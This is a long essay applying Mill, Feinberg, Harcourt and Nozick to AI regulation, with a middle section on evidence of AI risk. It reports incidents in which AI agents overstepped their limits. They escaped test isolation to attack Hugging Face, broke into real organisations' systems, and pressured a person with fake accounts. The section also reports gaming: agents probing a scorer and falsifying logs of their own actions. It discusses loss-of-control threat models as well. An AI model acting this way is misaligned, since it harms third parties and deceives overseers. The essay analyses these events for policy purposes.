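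Mill's comparison suggests an order for AI rules, starting with those that burden honest users least. Disclosure is the easiest to justify because, like the label on a poison, it leaves everyone free to buy. The main difference is that a druggist already knows arsenic is poisonous, while a developer has to test a model to find out what it can do. A duty to disclose therefore requires testing, which costs more than printing a label and may delay release. A full account of a model's dangers could also help an attacker, so some findings should go only to officials. Mill's reasoning supports such a duty if the tests can detect serious dangers and the delay is short. If the tests miss most dangers, disclosure will falsely reassure people.

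Records and customer checks correspond to Mill's register. A developer might verify who a customer is before letting him use a model to search for flaws in other people's software. Mill's reasoning supports this as long as the check is narrow, because he wanted registers for articles "adapted to be instruments of crime", and a general-purpose model can be used for almost anything. A log of every conversation would also record users' illnesses, quarrels and political opinions, which a druggist's register did not. Given how highly Mill valued individuality, he would have had strong reasons to oppose such a log.

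A register also works mainly through the fear of getting caught. That fear may deter someone who would poison a relative for an inheritance, but not an attacker who expects to die or a foreign intelligence service. It cannot deter an AI system that acts without a human customer. Even if conviction were certain, it would do little good after an epidemic. When a developer publishes a model's files for anyone to copy, there is no seller to keep a register, so Mill's middle course is no longer available. The state must then choose between requiring a warning and controlling publication to some degree.

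Mill's treatment of drink sellers in *On Liberty* is a better precedent for requiring permission before release than his discussion of the doctor's certificate. He objected to requiring a certificate for every purchase, whereas a developer would need approval only once, after which anyone could use the model, though a refusal would keep it from everybody. Mill would confine the drink trade to people of known respectability, regulate their opening hours, and withdraw the licence of a keeper whose house repeatedly caused breaches of the peace. He would not limit the number of public houses to make drink harder to get, because that inconveniences everyone on account of the few who abuse it.

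On that precedent, Mill's reasoning allows officials to require a permit that depends on the developer's conduct, such as whether it has finished its tests and protected its model from thieves. It does not allow them to set a quota on models, or to refuse one because they think society would be happier without it. Even a conduct-based permit is justified only if disclosure and customer checks are inadequate, and if officials can tell dangerous models from safe ones without holding up the safe ones for months.

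Mill also thought that a man convicted of violence while drunk could face a special penalty for getting drunk again, even though the law should leave other drinkers alone. By the same logic, a developer whose agents have already broken into another company's systems could be required to get permission that its rivals don't need. Anthropic's draft bill includes a power to block a model, but only if a judge finds a foreseeable and imminent danger. Using that power is more like stopping a man who is evidently preparing a crime.

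Mill wrote that taxing drink purely to make it harder to get differs only in degree from banning it. Opponents of a tax on AI risk might quote this remark, but Mill was discussing the harm that drinkers do to themselves. Pigou's tax makes people pay for harm to others, which Mill thought society was entitled to control.

Mill's argument permits banning a product only if it has no legitimate use, and no general-purpose model fits that description. But AI weakens one of his assumptions. He argued that the state could not restrict the murderer's poison without restricting everyone's, because arsenic works the same way whoever buys it. A developer, however, can train a model to refuse certain requests and still answer the rest. The state could therefore require developers to block a narrow capability, with a register for researchers who need access to it. Whether this would work depends on how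 often the refusals fail and how many honest users they turn away. If they fail easily and the capability could kill millions, it is unclear from Mill's text what the state may do, because no druggist in 1859 sold anything that dangerous.

### Feinberg's sliding scale

Nearly everything people do, including driving to work, puts others at some risk. *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* (2015) argues that a requirement of harm to others cannot separate good risks from bad ones. In *Harm to Others* (1984), the philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed a standard for doing so. He held that the graver a possible harm is, the less likely it has to be to justify prohibiting the conduct that threatens it. Legislators must weigh that risk against the value of the conduct, both to the person engaged in it and to others. *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales* expresses the same idea by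 extending the harm principle to the "unreasonable risk of harm".

Suppose one activity has a 1 in 100 chance of killing ten people, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 for the first and 10 for the second. If the two are equally useful, the state has a better case for restricting the second, even though it is a thousand times less likely to kill anyone. The arithmetic is only an illustration, because Feinberg did not believe anyone could calculate such things exactly and left the comparison to the legislator's "own fallible judgment".

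Developers can also appeal to Feinberg's standard. He thought that extremely valuable conduct could reasonably carry risks up to the point of "clear and present danger", a phrase from American free-speech law, and AI that cured most diseases would be extremely valuable. But only the value of the conduct a rule forbids counts against that rule. A testing rule forbids only release without tests, so society loses the benefit of having the model a few weeks or months sooner, whereas under a ban it loses everything the model could do. The same danger can therefore justify a testing rule without justifying a ban.

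He added another condition, which *Coercive public health policies need context-specific ethical justifications* quotes, that there should probably be no other means that works as well without doing more harm to other values. This makes Mill's comparison of precautions a requirement. If customer checks would reduce a danger as much as a licence would, and do less harm to other values, a legislature has no good reason to choose the licence.

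Feinberg's scale is weak in that it sets no minimum probability. Extinction is so grave that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it might seem to justify almost any prohibition, and anyone with enough imagination can describe a chain of events that ends in extinction. Prohibitions carry remote risks too. A ban on advanced AI might leave humanity without the tool it needed to stop a natural pandemic. Mill's requirement that a risk be definite helps because it calls for a specific and believable route to harm before anyone weighs the gravity of that harm against its probability. But the requirement doesn't specify how much probability is enough to justify a law, so a defender of AI rules needs both Mill's requirement and Feinberg's scale.

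### When everyone claims harm

In *The Collapse of the Harm Principle*, Harcourt (1999) doubts that the principle can still limit anything. His first example is Chicago, where more than 15 percent of the city had by then voted to close its bars and liquor stores. The campaign's defenders talked about home values and quality of life, and hardly mentioned the morality of drinking. Harcourt found the same change in arguments over pornography, loitering and gay bathhouses. Liberals had used the harm principle to keep the law away from conduct that was merely immoral, but their opponents learned to describe that conduct as harmful. Once both sides can point to a nontrivial harm, requiring harm excludes almost nothing, and the principle gives no way to compare one harm with another.

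AI policy seems open to the same treatment. Legislators can present rules about biased hiring software, false news, electricity use or teenage loneliness as protection from harm, and some of those rules may be good ones. White (2026) argues in *Free Riding on the Harm Principle* that this move is tempting because almost everyone accepts the simple form of the principle, so advocates use its popularity to support a contested account of harm. Using the example of compulsory vaccination, she argues that if refusing a vaccine harms others by weakening a collective protection, then overeating may harm them too, by straining the health system. White takes the point about popularity from Smith (2004), who argues in *The Hollowness of the Harm Principle* that the principle should be "retired from duty".

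Harcourt considers several replies. One is that the principle still protects a few acts, such as lies that defraud nobody. Another is that researchers can check whether the alleged harm is real. A third is to blame the criminal who comes in between, as opponents of gun control do when they say that people kill people. Harcourt answers that these replies overlook the values that determine which harms matter: human development for Mill, the prevention of suffering for the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, and personal autonomy for Feinberg.

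Developers could also use the third reply, since a terrorist who uses a model is responsible for what he does with it. But his responsibility need not relieve developers of all duties. In Mill's example, the druggist must keep a register of poison sales even though only the poisoner is guilty of murder.

The best reply to Harcourt starts by conceding that harm to others was never enough to justify interference. Verweij and Pierik (2026) make this concession in answering White in *Reconsidering Inducing Immunity?*. They argue that when a choice harms others, whether to interfere depends on proportionality. A compulsory programme against obesity would have to supervise people's meals and exercise for decades, while a vaccine takes one or a few injections. They accept that their version lacks the strict line they find in Mill between private and other-regarding choices.

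A defender of AI rules can keep that line. It still excludes rules to protect users from risks they choose for themselves, workers from fair competition, and believers from offence, but it leaves room for rules against an engineered epidemic, which is a harm in the ordinary sense of the word. In Harcourt's examples, the harm depends on a disputed account of what harms a neighbourhood or a relationship between the sexes. In the AI case, people mostly dispute how likely the deaths are and what it would cost to prevent them. These are hard questions that a better definition of harm would not settle.

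Another of Verweij and Pierik's arguments would make the problem worse. They treat protection from serious infection as a basic interest in its own right, so weakening it wrongs people even if nobody falls ill. Applied to AI, this would settle the question Mill left open, because exposing people to risk would itself count as harm. But driving to work would count as harm too, and the principle would again exclude almost nothing. It is safer to say that a risk matters because of the injury it may cause, and to use Feinberg's scale to decide which risks are worth restricting.

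Harcourt did not regret the collapse of the harm principle, because he thought people who have to compare harms openly might choose remedies better suited to them. Mill was already doing this in 1859, when he proposed that druggists keep a register of poison sales but opposed requiring buyers to get a doctor's certificate.

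## Whether the risk from AI is definite enough to regulate

Mill wanted the risk to be definite, and Feinberg wanted legislators to weigh its gravity against its probability. Nobody can apply either test to "AI risk" as a whole, because the term covers three dangers supported by very different evidence. People may use AI systems to hurt others, AI systems may cause damage that nobody intended, and people may lose control of systems far more capable than themselves.

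### Misuse by people

On 27 November 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people, announced that some of its online services were down. It soon confirmed a cyberattack, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee three days later that AI tools appeared to have enabled it. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the government has not identified the tools, and Burnham's assessment is not a forensic finding. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) reported that payments continued as normal and that the department had no evidence that the attackers had obtained personal details. The incident fell far below the thresholds in Anthropic's draft bill.

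The wider pattern is better established. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which took services down or compromised systems. The attackers exploited old weaknesses, and the agency said that the tools gave them nothing an ordinary attacker lacked, though the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. A critic could fairly conclude that developers are responsible only for the extra attacks, and that much of the remedy lies with organizations that leave old weaknesses unrepaired, as Coase's point about reciprocity would suggest. But the extra attacks could matter a great deal. In 2017 the NotPetya malware did roughly $10 billion of damage worldwide without any help from AI, so AI could lead to a cyberattack above the draft bill's $1 billion threshold just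 by making attacks of this known kind cheap enough for more people to attempt.

Tests suggest AI cyberattacks are becoming cheaper. In December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published results from its hardest simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network's most sensitive part in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). In April, AISI was still testing models on a small, weakly defended network.

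However, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defended the network. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh of the NCSC wrote that frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. With the safeguards off, the test measured the dangerous capability that safeguards have to contain. An ordinary customer does not have access to that capability, but someone who stole the model's files might.

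The evidence on biological weapons is weaker, and the best experiment so far supports the sceptics' view. Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks modelled on the work needed to produce a virus. Half could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, and the rest could use only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with about five (6.6 percent) in the internet-only group.

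With so few successes in either group, the trial cannot rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and when the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI help multiplied a novice's chance of success by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models were more than a year old by the end of 2026, and the trial did not test trained biologists, who may have more use for advice. Even so, the trial shows why legislators should be careful with exam scores. Götting and colleagues (2025) found that a leading model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on questions about practical laboratory problems, yet in the trial, models from the same period did not help significantly more novices complete the laboratory work.

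Dean Ball's position fits this evidence fairly well. He writes in Hyperdimensional that the cyber danger is already real and that the danger from biological weapons probably will be soon.

### Unauthorized action by AI systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and some 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents joined the attack even though they noted in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found no sign of a grand plan. Many agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn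 how the automated scorer worked. Some also falsified parts of the record of their own actions. METR found this in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it checked, always on a small scale.

METR's account has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could also redact the report. But METR took no payment for the work, and it says OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions apart from what the report notes. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack, so the central facts are not in dispute.

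After that disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, which belonged to three organizations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). One model, Opus 4.7, got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data and continued after recognizing that the company was real. Another, Mythos 5, published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company that the model had not targeted and did not know existed. A third model, which Anthropic had not released, stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

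That security company was clearly a third party, because it took no part in the test and had no warning of it. Two of the three organizations noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and without that contact they could not have sued.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making an AI system act as its developers intend). It saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and it says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. The type of failure matters little to the victims, just as the owner of a wood beside a railway loses the same timber whether the engine was badly designed or the driver was careless. But it matters for the choice of rule, because a company can prevent operational failures fairly cheaply, for example by checking whether a test machine is connected to the internet.

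Later evidence makes it harder to attribute all such behaviour to false beliefs about the test environment. In August AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents in its own cyber tests, all involving real external systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*). In the most serious case, agents running on Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an outside software project and created fake accounts to pressure a person into approving it. Nobody was harmed. When AISI repeated the situation and told the model, in various ways, that its target was a real person unconnected to the test, the model attacked just as often. Sometimes it agreed that an attack would be harmful and then attacked anyway (The Indian Express, *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*). Anthropic responded that its internal systems would have flagged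 the behaviour immediately.

Critics can reasonably reply that the incidents were accidents during cyber tests, in which developers or officials had removed safeguards and instructed the agents to attack something. A law that requires more tests might cause more of these accidents unless it also requires developers to contain the agents properly. The damage was also small. To treat a few stolen passwords as evidence of catastrophic risk, one has to argue that more capable agents would behave similarly and that some of them could reach a power grid or a hospital.

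In a pilot report of October 2025, Anthropic judged the risk that its Claude Opus 4 models would contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage to be very low, though not negligible. The company knows more about its models than anyone else does, but it also has an obvious interest in a low rating. The 2026 incidents do not refute the rating, since an AI system can be quite likely to break into a stranger's computer and still be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. However, a low rating for one model is only weak evidence that the next will be safe.

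### Loss of control over more capable systems

Nobody has observed this danger, and once it had fully occurred, people could do little about it. When Mattila asked David Krueger how powerful AI could lead to catastrophe, Krueger first admitted that "we do not actually know". He then described a world in which competition pushes companies and governments to hand one decision after another to AI, because those that insist on human judgement fall behind. In this scenario, machines come to run mines, factories, armies and the design of new machines. By the time people want to shut the system down, they depend on all of it and have no obvious place to start.

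Mattila objected that a poor village without basic infrastructure would hardly notice. Krueger replied that anyone who does without AI becomes an easy target for those who use it. His reply answers the objection about power, but it does not show that anyone would die. Much of Krueger's path also consists of voluntary transactions, and the externality argument does not apply to these. A liberal state could restrain the end of the path, where machines take or destroy what belongs to people, but Krueger finds that part the hardest to describe.

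The 2026 incidents make some of the steps less speculative. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents coordinated in large numbers, exceeded their instructions and tampered with the evidence. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. But the agents were trying to pass a test, and people eventually stopped them. Whether people could stop a far more capable system is still disputed.

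Forecasts cannot settle it either. The best-known figure is now mainly of historical interest. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests) gave a median estimate of 0.38 percent for human extinction caused by AI by 2100. Specialists in AI risk said 3 percent. Estimates since then have scattered even more widely:

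| Who and when | Question | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% (median) |
| Sceptical forecasters, 2024 | AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% (median) |
| Concerned experts, 2024 | The same | 20% (median) |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Krueger, 2026 | The end of humanity on the current path | Over 50% |

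The questions differ, so the estimates are not strictly comparable, but a range from about one in 800 to better than even is too wide to guide a legislature. When Grace and colleagues (2024) asked researchers about the same outcome arising specifically from a failure to control AI, the median answer rose from 5 to 10 percent, although one way of reaching an outcome cannot be more likely than the outcome itself. Different researchers answered the two questions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers, but the wording of a question seems to be able to double the median answer.

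Forecasting records do not help much in choosing between the camps. In 2022, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it won gold in July 2025. The specialists also underestimated progress, though by less. On the tournament's short-term questions, the institute found no correlation between people's accuracy and how worried they were about the long run. The 2024 figures for sceptics and concerned experts come from a project in which the two groups spent weeks debating each other and barely changed their estimates. Part of the disagreement was about timing, since both groups saw a substantial chance of a very bad outcome within the next thousand years.

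### Who has to prove what

Liberals usually place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a liberty. Mattila accepts strict controls on nuclear weapons because anyone can see what the weapons do, but says Krueger must show an AI apocalypse to be "plausible rather than merely imaginable". In *Rules for Robots*, the economist Broughel turns this burden into a procedure. The regulator must first produce evidence that a problem exists and is severe or systemic, since a few hand-picked examples prove little. Only then should it define success, list the alternatives (including doing nothing) and rank them. Broughel wrote soon after a 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development, and he thought the letter failed at the first step.

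Unauthorized action by AI agents is much closer to passing that step now than it was then. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have all disclosed instances of it, and a government institute has produced it in its own tests. This evidence would be hard to call anecdotal, but it is less clear whether the problem is severe.

The procedure works less well when the developer holds the evidence. Outsiders cannot know what an unreleased model can do, and the developer may not know either until it runs the tests. If the state had to prove that a model was dangerous before requiring a test, it could almost never require one. In similar situations, liberal legal systems require the side that has the facts to produce them, but the other side must still prove its case. A duty to test and disclose does roughly the same, and it does not follow that a developer must prove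 its model safe.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, call that stronger demand the "hard" precautionary principle, under which the law forbids any action that might endanger the public until the person who wants to act proves it harmless. They reject the principle because it ignores the harm that regulation can do. Broughel gives the example of golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, regulation delayed its arrival on the market by as much as ten years. Children went blind or died in the meantime. No new technology could meet the hard principle, and neither could most rules, since a rule might be dangerous too. The European Union uses a softer version, which weighs the cost of acting against the cost of not acting. A liberal can accept that version, but it is little more than cost-benefit analysis with an instruction to take uncertainty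 seriously.

### Pascal's mugging

Cost-benefit analysis has a weakness when the possible loss is enormous. In a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fortune. Pascal thinks this extremely unlikely, so the mugger raises the promised reward until even a minute chance of it is worth more than the wallet. Pascal, who decides by multiplying probabilities by payoffs, hands the wallet over. Broughel warns that talk of extinction can mislead legislators in the same way, because almost any law, however costly, looks justified if it slightly reduces the chance of losing everyone. He advises them to set such calculations aside and ask for evidence that the problem is real and that the proposed solution would work.

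This is good advice, but the sceptics' own estimate of 0.38 percent, or about 1 in 260, is clearly too large to ignore on grounds of size alone. The US Environmental Protection Agency generally wants a toxic waste site cleaned up when it raises a person's lifetime risk of cancer by more than 1 in 10,000, and nobody considers that a case of Pascal's mugging. How much people would charge to accept a 0.38 percent risk is a separate question. The better objection is to how the estimate was made. The agency can usually work from measured exposures and studies of animals or workers. The superforecasters were using their judgement about something that has never happened, and a different question might have produced a different answer.

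A claim resembles the mugger's when no evidence constrains it. He can promise ten times as much without changing anything else. AISI can test the prediction that agents will sometimes attack outsiders, and may find that they don't. The claim that a superintelligent system would kill everyone is harder to constrain, but evidence can still bear on it. If more capable models turned out to be steadily easier to control, people should lower their estimates of the risk. Anthropic saw a hint of this in July, when its newest model was the only one to stop, but it cautioned against drawing conclusions from three incidents.

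Broughel makes an exception for harms that are fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, where he thinks strict oversight can make sense. He says that legal restrictions would be reasonable if AI software were likely to give people easy access to dangerous pathogens. The evidence from Hong and colleagues suggests that mid-2025 models had not reached that point with novices. But it took a trial to find this out, and the trial will have to be repeated with newer models.

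### When the first proof is the catastrophe

Broughel prefers to wait and see in most cases. He doubts that this is adequate for existential risks, but presumes that early signs would appear before the worst happened. Waiting works for harms that are small and frequent. For decades, car crashes killed one or a few people at a time, and engineers and legislators learned something from each crash. Waiting fails when the first conclusive evidence of the danger is the catastrophe itself, because there may be nobody left to learn from it, or too many people may have died for the lesson to be worth having.

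Winter and Bullock add a practical version of this argument. A government needs years to recruit experts, build secure testing facilities and write workable legal powers. If it starts only when the danger is unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response, and its response may be clumsy and harsh. They therefore want governments to build that capacity now without restricting developers in the meantime. They would spend almost without limit, because they think a 5 percent chance of helping would justify the money many times over. This reasoning is close to the mugger's, but 5 percent is not a tiny chance, and the proposal would tax the public instead of restricting developers, although a libertarian may reply that taxation also infringes liberty.

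Without limits, the argument against waiting could also have been used against the first railway or the first vaccine, since no one could rule out a disaster that would come without warning. It deserves weight only when there is a specific route to the harm, evidence supports at least some of the steps, and the proposed measure would do tolerable harm if the legislature turned out to be wrong. A testing duty could meet the third condition if the tests are quick and the law expires unless Congress renews it. A ban on advanced chips would fail that condition because it would give up most of AI's potential benefits in medicine and many other fields. Winter and Bullock doubt that restrictions in democracies would even reduce the risk, because authoritarian states would probably continue the research.

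Krueger would answer that the modest measure is the one we cannot risk being wrong about. He left the British institute partly because he thought safety testing was immature and would give false assurance. If he is right, a government that relies on tests may believe it is protected until it is too late. AISI has since shown that its tests can find behaviour a developer would rather not see, but they can still miss the most serious danger. Krueger's criticism is a good reason to distrust a test that finds no danger, but it does not supply the missing evidence for a ban.

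Ball avoids most of this dispute because he doubts existential risk and supports rules only against catastrophic misuse. He thinks that libertarians who deny even this smaller danger will only briefly delay intervention by the national-security agencies. This argument is about tactics, and it depends on the danger being real. The evidence of 2026 supports him on cyberattacks. It also shows a danger he left out, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no human criminal directing them.

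## Nozick on prohibiting risky acts and paying compensation

Mill and Feinberg let legislators weigh a danger against the value of the conduct that creates it, but Nozick's view of rights mostly rules this out. On his view, the chance of curing diseases is not enough to justify a developer in endangering strangers, nor is the chance of saving lives enough to justify the state in stopping the developer. In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick tried to say when anyone may use force against an act that might turn out to harm nobody.

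To defend his own theory, Nozick had to answer anarchists such as the economist Murray Rothbard, who argued that private agencies could sell protection and that a state which shut them down would be initiating force against peaceful people. Nozick replied that the largest agency may stop outsiders from using dangerous methods to enforce their own rights, as long as it compensates them. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), the danger is that private enforcement exposes everyone nearby to open conflict, or at least to the fear of it.

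Nozick's minimal state therefore rests on a power to prohibit risky acts. A libertarian who accepts that state can still argue about which risks are serious enough to prohibit, but cannot insist that the state always wait until someone gets hurt. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick's justification fails at every step and that believers in natural rights should doubt whether any state is legitimate. A critic who uses Warren's argument against AI rules is making an objection that applies equally to every other law.

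### How small a chance of harm

Killing a stranger violates his rights, and Nozick asks how small a risk of killing him would violate them too. If any risk at all is enough, nobody may drive a car or run a railway. Hayenhjelm and Wolff (2012) call this the "problem of paralysis" in their survey *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions*, and say that in practice individuals cannot have a right against all exposure to risk. Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) go further in *The paralysis argument*. They argue that because everyday acts have large, unforeseeable effects in the distant future, the usual moral constraints on doing harm imply, absurdly, that we should do as little as possible.

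The opposite extreme, that only certain harm violates rights, is no better, because it implies that a man who plays Russian roulette on a passer-by does nothing wrong unless the gun fires. The line must lie somewhere between the two extremes, but there is no better reason to set it at a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm than at 1 in 20,000, and it would be odd to use the same cutoff for a broken arm and a death.

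Nozick considered letting the cutoff fall as the harm gets worse. On this proposal, an act violates someone's rights if

p × H ≥ k,

where p is the probability of harm to that person, H is the size of the harm, and k is a value that stays the same for all acts. Suppose k is $100 and we count a death as a loss of $10 million. The cutoff for a risk of death is then 1 in 100,000, and for a risk of losing $1,000 it is 1 in 10.

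It is hard to choose k, the level of expected harm at which an act violates rights. A k of $100 would permit thefts of up to $99, but natural-rights theorists hold that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If k is a penny, however, imposing a one-in-a-billion chance of death violates rights, and driving becomes impermissible. Nozick suspected that anyone who starts from probabilities will find any threshold arbitrary, and that a better theory would sort risky acts by some other feature, but he knew of no satisfactory theory that did.

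Small risks also add up. If ten developers each release a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the combined chance is about 1 in 1,000. Nozick thought it needlessly strict to ban every such act when only the total is dangerous. If only some are banned, someone has to decide which may go ahead, by taxing them or by judging which are valuable enough. He observed that people without a government have no institution entitled to make that decision. A legislature writing an AI law does not face this difficulty, but a liberal may still dislike the decision it has to make. Nozick admired a proposal for tradable pollution permits, and regretted only that a central authority would have to set the total.

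### Three ways to treat a risky act

Having found no line, Nozick set out three ways to treat an act that might cross someone's boundary, his term for the limit that a person's rights place on what others may do to him:

1. Prohibit the act and punish it, even if it turns out to harm nobody.
2. Permit it on condition that the person who does it compensates anyone he actually harms.
3. Permit it on condition that he compensates everyone he exposes to the risk, harmed or not.

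Most accident law follows the second option. The third resembles the higher wages that dangerous jobs pay whether or not the worker gets hurt. Nozick showed that people could turn either option into the other. Under the third, they could pool their payments and give the money to the victims. Under the second, a person could sell the right to any future payout. If his estate would receive $10 million for his death and the chance of death is 1 in 100,000, a company would pay him at most $100 for that right today.

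McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, explains why the second arrangement is usually enough. Someone with a reliable guarantee of full compensation is no worse off for bearing the risk, because either he is not harmed or he is compensated for the harm. Nobody has to know the probability of harm, which would be a great advantage with AI, where estimates of the worst risk differ widely.

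But the developer must be able to honor the guarantee. One without the assets to pay damages could not, and after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or collect. The third arrangement avoids this problem by paying people while they are alive, and a proposal to charge AI companies in advance builds on the same idea. But this arrangement again requires knowing the probability of harm, and Nozick expected the cost of calculating and making so many payments to be enormous. Prohibition therefore looks most plausible for the part of the risk that a developer could never compensate for.

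None of the options Nozick lists lets someone impose a serious risk without compensating anyone. AI developers today are roughly in that position for any damage that exceeds what they are worth. The closest the chapter comes to a defence of this is the legal philosopher Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death. For example, each of us accepts some danger from other drivers in exchange for being able to drive. Nozick thought this less fair than compensating people, since a child who dies in a crash never got to drive. With frontier AI, almost everyone is in the child's position, because a handful of companies create the risk and the rest of the world gets no similar power to impose risks on them. People may get cheaper goods and better medicine in return, but that is a different bargain from Fried's, and nobody has offered it to them.

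### Why a promise to pay may not be enough

Nozick gave reasons for sometimes prohibiting an act even when the person doing it could pay for the harm. One is that merely compensating the victim afterwards leaves the whole gain with the person who acts, and Nozick saw no justification for one side always getting everything. Suppose a company would pay up to $100 to run a cable across your garden, and you would accept no less than $60. If you bargain, the price will fall somewhere between the two. If the company may lay the cable first and compensate you afterwards, it owes you only the $60 that leaves you no worse off, and it keeps the whole $40 gain.

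A developer that compensated people only for the risk would divide the gains from AI in the same way. But this argument supports a ban only where the developer could have asked for consent first. Nozick accepted that an act may sometimes go ahead without consent when the victims are unknown or negotiation would cost too much, and no developer could bargain with eight billion people. On this point, Nozick's position favors developers, provided that they actually pay compensation.

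His second reason is fear. Someone who hears that a neighbour slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 might think the neighbour was lucky. But if a man tells him, "I may break your arm in the next month", and promises the same $2,000, he will spend the month afraid. The attacker could compensate his victims for their fear as well as their injuries, but nobody would compensate the people who were afraid and never got attacked. The public therefore has an interest in stopping such acts. It has much less interest in stopping someone from borrowing cars without permission and paying for them, because that does not frighten people in the same way.

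Fear is a poor basis for AI law, because frightened people can be wrong. Nozick applied his argument from fear only to acts that cross someone's boundary, so a translator's fear of losing customers gives her no claim. He also admitted that people who grew up amid frequent, random violence might learn to tolerate it, in which case fear would not explain much. A calm public also doesn't show that an act is safe. In chapter 5, Nozick imagines a man who decides whom to punish by reading tea leaves. Others may stop him even if he does it only once every ten years, too seldom to frighten society generally. The reason for stopping him must then be the danger itself, and defenders of AI rules would do better to rely on danger than on opinion polls.

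Finally, some harms cannot be repaired. Nozick left open whether any payment can make up for a death. If none can, a rule that permits killing only with full compensation in effect prohibits it, because nobody could meet the condition. He also asked how a person can know that the compensation he might owe will not exceed his means, and whether he could insure against that. Hayenhjelm (2018), in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, draws on a similar thought in looking for a principle that would rule out the kinds of risk that have led to catastrophe in the past without halting desirable progress. Part of her answer is that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm greater than anyone could realistically repair.

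This principle fits frontier AI better than the argument from fear does, because a developer could cause far more damage than it could repair. Like Feinberg's scale, though, it needs some minimum probability of harm.

Compensation also fails to deter people who expect to get away with it. If p is the chance of getting caught, G the gain from the act, and L everything the offender must then pay or suffer, the act remains attractive whenever

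p × L < (1 − p) × G.

Suppose an offender gains $1 million if he escapes and loses $2 million if he is caught. With a 30 percent chance of getting caught, his expected gain of $0.7 million exceeds his expected loss of $0.6 million. Nozick concluded that penalties on top of compensation may be necessary. Most of the organizations that Claude models broke into noticed nothing at the time, so a legislator cannot assume that the probability of getting caught is close to 1.

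### The epileptic driver and the roulette player

Nozick also considered what the people who gain from a prohibition owe to the person they stop. His main example is a driver with epilepsy, who is more dangerous at the wheel than most people. He might drive all his life without hurting anyone, but nobody can tell in advance whether he will. In a society that depends on cars, a ban leaves him paying for taxis or a chauffeur. Nozick thought that others may keep him off the road but must compensate him for that disadvantage, because he bears it for their safety.

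Yet people who stop a man from playing Russian roulette on them owe him no compensation. A factory's neighbors also owe nothing to a manufacturer who is forbidden to use an efficient but very risky process. Nozick first tried to separate these cases from the driver's by asking whether nearly everyone engages in the activity. Most people drive, and very few play roulette with other people's lives. But the answer depends on how one describes the act. Playing roulette is also a way of having fun, and using the dangerous process is a way of earning a living, and nearly everyone does those things.

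He therefore considered how a prohibition affects the person it restricts. When an act might harm others but is not certain to, his principle of compensation requires payment to people whom the prohibition disadvantages compared with the normal situation. Losing one's most profitable option is not a disadvantage in this sense if other good options remain. A manufacturer who must switch from a process that earns $10 million to a safe one that earns $4 million loses $6 million, but he can still run a business like everyone else, so nobody owes him the difference.

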